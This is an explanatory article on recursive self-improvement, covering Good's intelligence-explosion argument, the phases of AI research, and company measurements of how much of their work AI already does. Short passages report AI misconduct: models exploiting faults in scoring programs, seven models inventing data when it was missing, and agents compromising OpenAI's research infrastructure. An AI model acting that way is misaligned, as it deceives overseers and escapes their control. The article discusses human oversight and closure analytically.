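# Recursive self-improvement: AI systems that build their own successors

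## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. An AI that writes part of the software for training its successor contributes in a small way. In the full form, AI systems would design, train and test their successors without human involvement. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, when no machine could do any of this work. It has become a practical matter because the companies that build the most advanced AI now use AI for a growing share of their programming and experiments.

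Researchers disagree about how much of that range the term covers, so two of them may look at the same company and reach different conclusions about whether RSI has begun.

### Some basic vocabulary

An AI *model* is a very large collection of numbers, together with the rules for using them to compute an output, such as an answer, from an input, such as a question. Developers set the numbers by *training* the model, which means running a program that adjusts them little by little, over an enormous number of examples and trial tasks, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Training leaves the model's abilities spread across billions of numbers that people mostly cannot read. This is one reason developers do not improve a model by editing lines, as they do with ordinary software. Instead, the *successor*, the next and more capable model, is usually a newly trained one.

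Users usually interact with a model through an AI *system*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines as one or more models plus other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An *agent* is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little or no human supervision. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug can read the code, change it, run the tests and try something else if they fail. Much of the work of building AI involves similar steps.

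*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. *Software progress* is improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gives better AI from the same compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers of how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year in what the study calls effective compute. The study rounds this down to 10 and describes it as quite uncertain. Software progress is the largest of the three factors, and the one that AI systems doing research could speed up directly,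 without waiting for new chip factories.

*Alignment* has two current uses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The Singapore document uses it to mean the work of giving AI that tendency. In both uses, an aligned system has the aims and behaviour its developers intend.

### Good's argument

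The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Here is his argument with the unstated steps filled in.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. People managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are. So it could design a machine better than itself.
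4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the step repeats.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. People who quote the passage often leave out its final condition, included in Gizmodo's version, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

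Steps 1 to 3 nearly follow from the definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, in which the first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Good leaves this step implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The definition doesn't guarantee that the third AI improves on the second by as much as the second improved on the first. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, the series continues but the gains shrink, and there is no explosion. An explosion follows only if each round's gains are large enough and come quickly enough, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. Economists and others have since tried to write these conditions as growth equations.

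Good had been more guarded a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). In that version, engineers start with a machine that has the mental potential of a small lizard. They then spend far more money to build one that matches a human baby, and slightly more to build one that matches the infant Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. But he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work. He considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

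The missed dates count against Good as a forecaster, but they weaken his argument less, because it is about what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists, not when one will be built. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good, and before that to lectures in 1949 in which John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones.

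### From self-rewriting programs to automated research

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Ord credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses it in a glossary entry for "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve itself, though the main text tends to use "recursive self-enhancement". Yudkowsky pictured a single program that rewrites itself very fast until it is superintelligent.

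According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's term "recursive self-improvement" covers only self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself doesn't qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs. The same paper gives the strictest version of the idea as the "Gödel machine" of computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the change is beneficial.

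The idea of an AI rewriting its own code does not fit today's models well, because most of what a model can do comes from numbers set during training and very little from code. People now use the term more broadly as a result. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, separates an "easy" kind from a "hard" kind. In the easy kind, AI systems replace human researchers and train a new model from scratch, as if GPT-5 were to train GPT-6. In the hard kind, GPT-5 would turn itself into something with a different and more efficient design while keeping all its memories and goals. The post suggests that neural networks, the type of model now in use, may not allow the hard kind at all.

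The post also claims that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment, since the AI makes no successor. That doesn't seem to follow, because the definition only stipulates that the goals survive the rewrite, and an AI that began with bad goals would keep them. In the easy kind, by contrast, a newly trained model does not automatically share the goals of the model that trained it.

One reply to the post adds a looser definition. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells a programming agent called Claude Code. According to the reply, Claude Code writes most of the code used to improve it. People still run the project, but the AI is speeding up its own development, and the reply describes this as partial RSI, one point on a continuum.

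Research papers use the term even more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, lists uses of "self-improvement" including a model that revises its answer before giving it, a model that trains on data it has produced, an agent that rewrites its own code, and a system that conducts AI research by itself. Revising an answer is hardly recursive, since the model itself doesn't change. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring that the system keep its modifications and use the revised version for further improvement. An agent can meet this requirement by repeatedly redesigning the software around an unchanged model, but Ord thinks such a loop is very unlikely to take off, because everything else that makes AI better would stay the same.

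### Narrow and broad definitions

The narrowest widely used definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They describe at length how much of Anthropic's work Claude already does, but write that "we are not there yet".

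Ord uses the term "very inclusively". His definition covers AI that edits its own files and AI that builds an entirely new system, whether people do almost all the work or none of it. It also applies whether capabilities explode, progress speeds up by some multiple, or the gains fizzle out. By this definition, RSI has been under way for some time. One of Ord's minor examples is a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. Ord and Anthropic don't disagree about the facts here, but Favaro and Clark reserve the term for the end point of the process, while Ord uses it for every stage.

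Genewein and colleagues also define RSI broadly, as AI facilitating its own research and development, and they add that the "self" is purely structural: it means only that the process feeds back into itself. Their main contribution is to ask what one round hands on to the next. They distinguish three mechanisms, each with a parallel in human evolution:

- **Code and designs.** AI systems produce better architectures, training methods or chips for the next generation. The parallel is genetic change, except that AI can alter its own "genes" quickly and deliberately.
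- **Data.** AI systems produce proofs, software tools, worked solutions and other material that saves later systems from doing the same thinking again, or that later models train on. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play in chess and Go this way, with a fixed design and data from its own games. The human parallel is culture.
- **Cooperation among many agents.** Agents specialise and divide the work, and the resources they save go into more agents and further specialisation. Einstein, the authors remark, could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather.

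The evidence for these is uneven. Genewein and colleagues think that improvement through data may already be happening, as models spend more computation on reasoning and so produce better material. They are much less sure about cooperation, because today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial. The list is useful because a definition based on self-rewriting code would leave out much of it. For example, a company could forbid its models to change their own code and still have a feedback loop running through its training data.

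Broad definitions have a drawback too, because they make it easy to mistake more AI involvement for a loop that sustains itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against this inference, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test to prevent it. Each system must help build a successor for which the next advance takes less work, or for which the same resources produce a bigger advance, and these gains must continue across generations. A company could automate 90% of its research and still fail the test if none of its new models made further progress easier.

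Recursive self-improvement (RSI) works best as an umbrella term for any process in which AI helps produce better AI, which then contributes even more. Anthropic's narrow case then needs its own name, *full self-building* or full RSI. An *intelligence explosion*, an acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less, is one possible result of RSI but not part of its definition.

### Three possible courses

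Favaro and Clark imagine "at least three" futures. In *levelling off*, AI capabilities stop growing or grow much more slowly. This could happen because chips or electricity run short, or because more compute and data never produce research judgment, the ability to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In *partial automation*, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, and the pace depends on whatever has not sped up, such as people's capacity to review the AI's work. In *full self-building*, AI systems build their successors and the pace depends largely on compute. People mainly oversee the systems, which means knowing what they are doing, judging it, and correcting or stopping it. Favaro and Clark consider levelling off unlikely, think the world is probably heading into partial automation, and call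 full self-building plausible if the technical trends continue.

This way of dividing the possibilities is Anthropic's, and the company sells the systems in question, so it has a commercial interest in the belief that they are improving quickly. Much of the evidence in the essay comes from its own staff and internal records. The three possibilities are also not fully distinct. Favaro and Clark put a shortage of chips and power under levelling off, but a milder shortage would look just like slow partial automation, and a period of partial automation could come before either of the other two.

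## What would an AI system have to do to build its successor by itself?

To build its successor alone, an AI system would have to do all the work that people at an AI company now do between one model and the next. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks research and development at leading AI companies into more than sixty tasks in six groups. It is named after O*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.

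### Six phases of work

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company behind ChatGPT uses the same groups, which it calls phases, to classify the work its researchers give to AI agents. Here they are with the main jobs of making a model placed under them:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Choosing a research direction belongs here, and so does the decision to release a finished model.
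2. Design research ideas and engineering plans, including the small experiments that will test them.
3. Build the code and datasets, including practice environments, which are sets of tasks with a program that scores each attempt.
4. Run the training and the evaluations, keep the hardware working and serve the finished model to users.
5. Analyse experiments, models, deployments and work from outside the company.
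6. Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

A new model passes through these phases many times before its release. The main training run, or *pre-training*, teaches it to predict an enormous collection of text and other material. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into a useful assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in practice environments, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Epoch AI considered arranging its list by these stages, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under each one.

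Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement). At 4, the AI completes most of the task, but a person supervises, corrects the AI and approves the result. To build its successor by itself, an AI system would need a 5 on every essential task.

### One improvement, from idea to release

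Suppose a model late in pre-training already predicts much of its training text well, so more practice on that text teaches it little. An AI proposes a filter that finds and removes such passages using little compute.

Companies call savings of this kind *compute multipliers*. Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), explains that a 4x multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. In this example, the filter is a 2x multiplier, so it halves the compute needed to train the same model, but the AI doesn't have this figure yet.

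The AI must first decide whether the filter deserves chips and time that could go to something else. Nobody can judge that choice when the AI makes it, and finding out whether it was right may take months. If the filter works, the company learns that the idea was good, but not whether a rejected idea would have been better. If it fails, the idea may have been bad, or the AI may have carried it out badly.

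Researchers have made some progress on checking part of this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey of 1,250 papers, describes a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals taken from submissions to a machine-learning conference, each with the human reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models judged the proposals, and all twelve were too optimistic. But judging a proposal is the easier part. The AI would also have to think of directions worth considering, and notice when a question that still scores well is no longer worth the effort. The surveyed papers include no reliable check for that. According to Yang, an expert quoted in the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026), a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks for itself.

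In the design phase, the AI turns its idea into a plan. It has to define "little left to teach" precisely enough for a program to measure, choose the small models for the first trials, and say in advance what result would make it abandon the idea. Other models can criticise the plan within minutes, but the experiment has to run before anyone knows whether their criticism is right.

Building gives the quickest feedback. When the AI writes the filter and changes the training code, a mistake often makes the program crash or fail a test right away. But a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. The filter might discard most of the text in some less common language, and a test that only checks whether the filter runs would not show this. Practice environments have a similar problem, because a model can earn high scores by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

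Next the AI has to run the experiment. It can train small models in hours and repeat the trial many times, but the main run may take months and costs too much to repeat freely. So the AI has to predict the result of the main run from the small ones. Small-scale results may not carry over, however. Anthropic reports that a method its agents found in a small safety project did not transfer cleanly to its full-scale models. During the main run, the AI also has to keep a large cluster of machines busy, restart whatever fails, and watch for trouble. A run that goes slightly worse than it should is much harder to spot than a crash.

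The filter also has to work alongside the company's other improvements. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes its multipliers as stacking, so two 2x savings would give 4x. Savings multiply this way only if the two methods save different work. If an earlier method already removes some of the same repetitive text, the two together will save less than 4x, and the AI has to find this out before it starts the main run.

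In the analysis phase, the AI must first check whether the saving was real by comparing the new method with the old one after giving both the same amount of tuning. It must then find out what else changed in the successor, including whether the successor lost abilities, gained dangerous ones or stopped behaving as intended. Benchmarks produce scores quickly, but a score can rise without an improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Checking behaviour is even harder, particularly if the successor is more capable than the AI examining it.

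Finally, the AI has to communicate what it found. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write memos for one another as human researchers do. People would still need accurate memos to know what the systems were doing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a test in which researchers gave seven leading models tasks where the honest answer was that the job could not be done. When data were missing, all seven made up data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. A reader can catch this by comparing the report with the experiment's records, but that takes far longer than reading the report.

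The company then returns to the first phase and decides whether to release the successor. Evaluations can inform this decision, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems.

### Why some phases are easier to check

The survey ranks the available checks by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they don't accept false proofs. Tests and benchmarks come next, and are reliable but incomplete. Then come models that judge other models' work, which are limited by their own competence, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. Across the papers, self-improvement has worked best where the check was strongest, though the survey observed this pattern and didn't measure it. Most building work can be checked with proof checkers, tests or benchmarks, but choosing a direction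 mostly has to rely on models' judgments or a model's confidence in its own answer.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 22 fields and reaches a similar conclusion. Whether a field has a self-improvement loop depends on whether a machine can check the results, not on how good models are at the work. In five of the fields, models are already competent but no machine can check their results. This conclusion depends heavily on the paper's own placement of each field, and the paper acknowledges that a different result could show the pattern to be an artefact of those placements.

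The phases of building a successor depend on one another. OpenAI warns that a failure at any part of the research process can hold back the whole loop. An AI that did 55 of Epoch AI's tasks very well might still be unable to build a successor alone.

An AI system might get around some of its weaknesses, however. Epoch AI allows that future systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out what mattered. An AI could also compensate for poor judgment by testing many more ideas. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems to describe much of the work accurately. But every extra experiment uses compute, so an AI that chose its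 experiments badly would need more chips to make the same progress.

### Degrees of closure

People can leave this process gradually. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes three degrees of *closure*, according to who checks an improvement:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. An engineer would read the filter's code and the results of the small trials before anything else happened.
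- With a *human on the loop*, tests or scores decide automatically which changes survive, while people audit the outcomes and control release.
- In a *closed loop*, the system proposes, checks and applies its improvements without human review.

In nearly all the papers in the survey, a human supervises the AI system and can intervene. The survey can only include what companies publish, so it may miss the most advanced cases.

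A development process that runs without people is not necessarily effective. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole process, including any people in it, and uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of AI's potential contribution to research that reaches later systems. A company could score highly on this measure with many people still involved, if they evaluated and adopted the AI's ideas efficiently, while an agent that worked entirely alone would score badly if most of its ideas failed evaluation or never reached the successor.

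Closure also does not determine how much the system may change. The survey defines *bounded self-refinement* as improvement against a fixed external check. For example, an AI could search unattended for the training method that reaches a certain test score with the least compute. It could not alter the test, and its gains would shrink as it approached the best available method. In *open-ended* RSI, the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. For example, it could replace the test if it decided that the test no longer measured anything important.

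A loop can therefore be closed and still bounded. One system in the survey ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without people, but people had set the objective. Full self-building probably could not stay bounded for many generations. Successors would eventually do so well on the old tests that the results could no longer be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones. If no people were involved, an AI would have to write the new tests. A mistake in those tests could then misdirect every later improvement, with no fixed standard outside the loop to reveal it.

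### What has to improve

Even a closed loop that keeps producing better models may not be getting better at improvement, as Yudkowsky's strict sense of RSI requires. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, express the difference with a simple formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is whatever the system is improving, such as a model or the software around it, and k counts the rounds. Φ is the feedback, such as test results or human comments. I is the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. For recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense, both X and the improver have to get better.

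In the invented example, X is the company's model and I is the AI researcher together with its procedures for running and judging trials. If the company uses the successor as the next AI researcher, part of the improver changes automatically, but whether it improves depends on what the successor is good at. With the compute saved by the filter, the company might train a model that writes better code but is no better at choosing experiments. The next round would then gain less than expected from the model's test scores.

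*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction with three levels. An agent at the first level adapts its plan during a task. An agent at the second level also carries lessons from one task to later ones, but its updating procedure never changes. The updating procedure itself changes only at the third level, which is RSI. Another procedure must make that change, and it may be fixed or able to revise itself. A system can therefore have a fixed part even at the third level, and anyone claiming RSI should identify that part.

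### The five-level roadmap

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed a finer scale in a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, they examine RSI partly as an answer to the rising cost of developing advanced AI. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels, which follow the decisions that people hand over:

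| Level | What the AI does | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Programs a filter that people have specified |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | Notices the wasted compute and thinks of the filter |
| 3 and 4 | Takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release | Chooses the successor's training material and updates the successor in use |
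| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | Replaces the procedure for finding and testing such methods |

The researchers placed 75.4% of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A paper can reach Level 5 because its system is allowed to change its own improvement process, even if the changes achieve little. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem.

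The levels also don't match the degrees of closure. An AI could run unattended for a month at Level 1, following a procedure that people wrote. At Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases. The roadmap is useful for asking which decisions an AI controls, but not for measuring how fast the AI works or how much human help it needs.

### Chips, power, money and permission

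An AI that did well in all six phases would still need chips, electricity and money to pay for both. Anthropic leaves these out of its definition of full RSI, which assumes "enough compute". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows an autonomous process to rely on human infrastructure, as long as anyone describing the process says how much people are involved and where.

An AI system could reasonably count as building its successor without making the chips, since human researchers get credit for models that run on chips made by others. In a *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods for existing chips. In a wider loop, it also improves the chips, or the factories and power plants they depend on. The two loops could behave very differently. AI has already made small contributions to hardware, such as simpler circuits for Google's AI chips.

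Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors for software (3), chips (1.5) and spending (2.5) to get growth in effective compute of about 11-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress alone, each year would bring two years' worth, so the software factor would rise to 3 × 3 = 9 and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. If AI instead doubled only the pace of chip improvement, the chip factor would rise to 2.25 and effective compute would grow about 17-fold a year. The software figure assumes that research could go twice as fast without more chips for experiments, which may not be possible.

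A wider loop would also run more slowly, at least at first. The company could use the invented filter in its next training run, but a better chip has to be manufactured before anyone can train a model on it, and a new factory takes years to build. A software loop is limited to the chips available, while the wider loop could eventually supply more of them. Anyone who claims that AI has begun to build itself should therefore specify which loop they mean. *Full self-building* here requires only the software loop.

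Permission is harder to classify than electricity, because giving it can be part of the work. Someone who keeps a data centre running takes no part in designing the model, but someone who studies the successor's evaluations and decides whether it may train the next model is doing some of the analysis and decision-making. AI is not yet building its successors alone if each generation needs that person's approval, even if it does everything else. If the process continues unless a person stops it, AI is building its successors alone, and the power to stop it is a form of oversight. People can use such power in practice. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

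## How much of the work of building AI do AI systems already do?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems now do a large and growing share of the coding and day-to-day research work, while people set the priorities and often step in. Both companies published figures on this between June and September 2026. Most of the figures measure things that are easy to count, such as lines of code or hours of agent time. It is much less certain how much research progress each line or hour represents.

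### Code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's June essay. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers only code that became part of the company's shared software, so it leaves out scripts and experimental code that were never merged. Including those, Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more. If anything, 80% is slightly low, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than people.

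A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more output, since Claude might only be writing code that engineers used to write themselves. So Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2024 level. (Elsewhere the essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which is a slightly different comparison because output was already rising in 2025.) Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the increase therefore came within about six months.

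Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It judges the quality of the code largely by staff opinion. Many of its engineers thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can be merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had caused past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs.

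### Whole tasks

According to OpenAI's September figures, by mid-August 2026 agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

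Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, so we can't conclude from them that AI does three quarters of OpenAI's research. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. One researcher can also run several agents at once on work that a person would have done in an hour, or not bothered to do.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. That category had grown by August, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This probably reflects who makes the decisions, since people still set OpenAI's research priorities. But volume is a poor guide to the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code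 takes thousands of lines.

Some of OpenAI's better evidence is indirect and doesn't depend on people estimating their own productivity or on AI scoring. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main internal channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel where people answer them. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more compute by then, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

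Both companies have tried to measure how often agents succeed. Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic estimates it would normally take.

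A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may rate Claude's work too highly. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. Engineers presumably learn which problems Claude handles well and give it more of those, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to score the results, but a task can count as a success even if a person had to step in. Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of these would probably not have counted as successes under Anthropic's definition, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

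The steepest rise appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. The share of work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The share depends heavily on where the company draws the line between high-level and closer supervision. It could jump even if Claude's need for help fell gradually, because many kinds of task could cross the line within a few months. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the change that the company wants to watch for, from AI that "collaborates" with people to a stage where "AI leads" and makes decisions such as which direction research should take.

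OpenAI instead set a milestone in the autumn of 2025, which was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It now says it has met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how often a person may intervene, so a system could meet it and still need a lot of steering. It also doesn't require the system to choose its own tasks. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

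### Choosing the next step

Claude does very well when people have fixed the goal and the way to score it, as in Anthropic's tests on speeding up training code and on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic has also tried to measure a small part of research judgment, the ability that it considers the main gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. The test worked like this:

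1. Anthropic collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing.
2. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour, a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. There were 129 of these moments.
3. It showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next.
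4. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the moments (about 66). Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, did so in 64% (about 83).

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose, very roughly, that every moment in research is one kind or the other, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then have the better suggestion more than half the time only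 if researchers made strong moves in less than about a third of moments. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers, though Anthropic doesn't report how common each kind of moment is.

Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased, and the result is fairly reassuring, because a judge biased towards Claude's suggestions would have favoured them in both sets. But hindsight could still distort the scores. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This would tend to raise the models' scores in the first set, where the researcher's choice had visibly gone wrong, and lower them in the second, where it had worked.

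The improvement between models is probably more informative than either percentage, because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic calls it an early signal and argues that daily research is largely a chain of such next steps. That may be true of debugging a training run, but it is less clear that the skill carries over to choosing a research programme, where results may take months to arrive and a judge has no finished session to consult.

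### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa has tried to work out how much more research an engineer gets done while merging eight times as much code. His estimate is his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. He starts from a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else (thinking, writing, discussing results), and β is the share of working time that went into code before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β to one half, about the middle of the guesses people gave him when he asked. With M = 8, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

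This formula assumes one particular answer to the question of how far extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. In each case he works out what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold:

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
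|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (σ = 0.5) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers have little use for more of it and spend their time elsewhere, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. In the extreme case, where extra code is useless without more of everything else, code output could at most have doubled.

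The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa holds fixed for simplicity. In the first formula, a researcher who used to spend 30% of the day coding would gain a factor of 1.9, and one who spent 70% would gain 4.3. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth what it was before. Kwa gives three reasons why it may be worth less:

- **Wordier code.** In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote more lines for a task when they could use AI, somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many. With the middle figure, 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain in research output comes to between 1.84 and 2.08.
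- **Barely useful code.** People at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Anthropic has a grander example. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so it didn't save the company four years of labour.
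- **Misspent time.** The formulas assume that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Some may be writing more code because it has become more fun.

Kwa's first estimate could also be too low, because he assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Considering all this, he chooses about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate of the gain from coding agents alone. That seems plausible, though his assumptions support a fairly wide range around it. It is also an estimate of how much a researcher gets done, and the pace of AI progress depends on compute as well.

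### Estimates by the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the barely useful work. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

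There is good reason to discount such answers. In the same early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial is now weak evidence of how useful AI is, because the models were much weaker than today's and some of the developers had little practice with them. It is still relevant to polls because it showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

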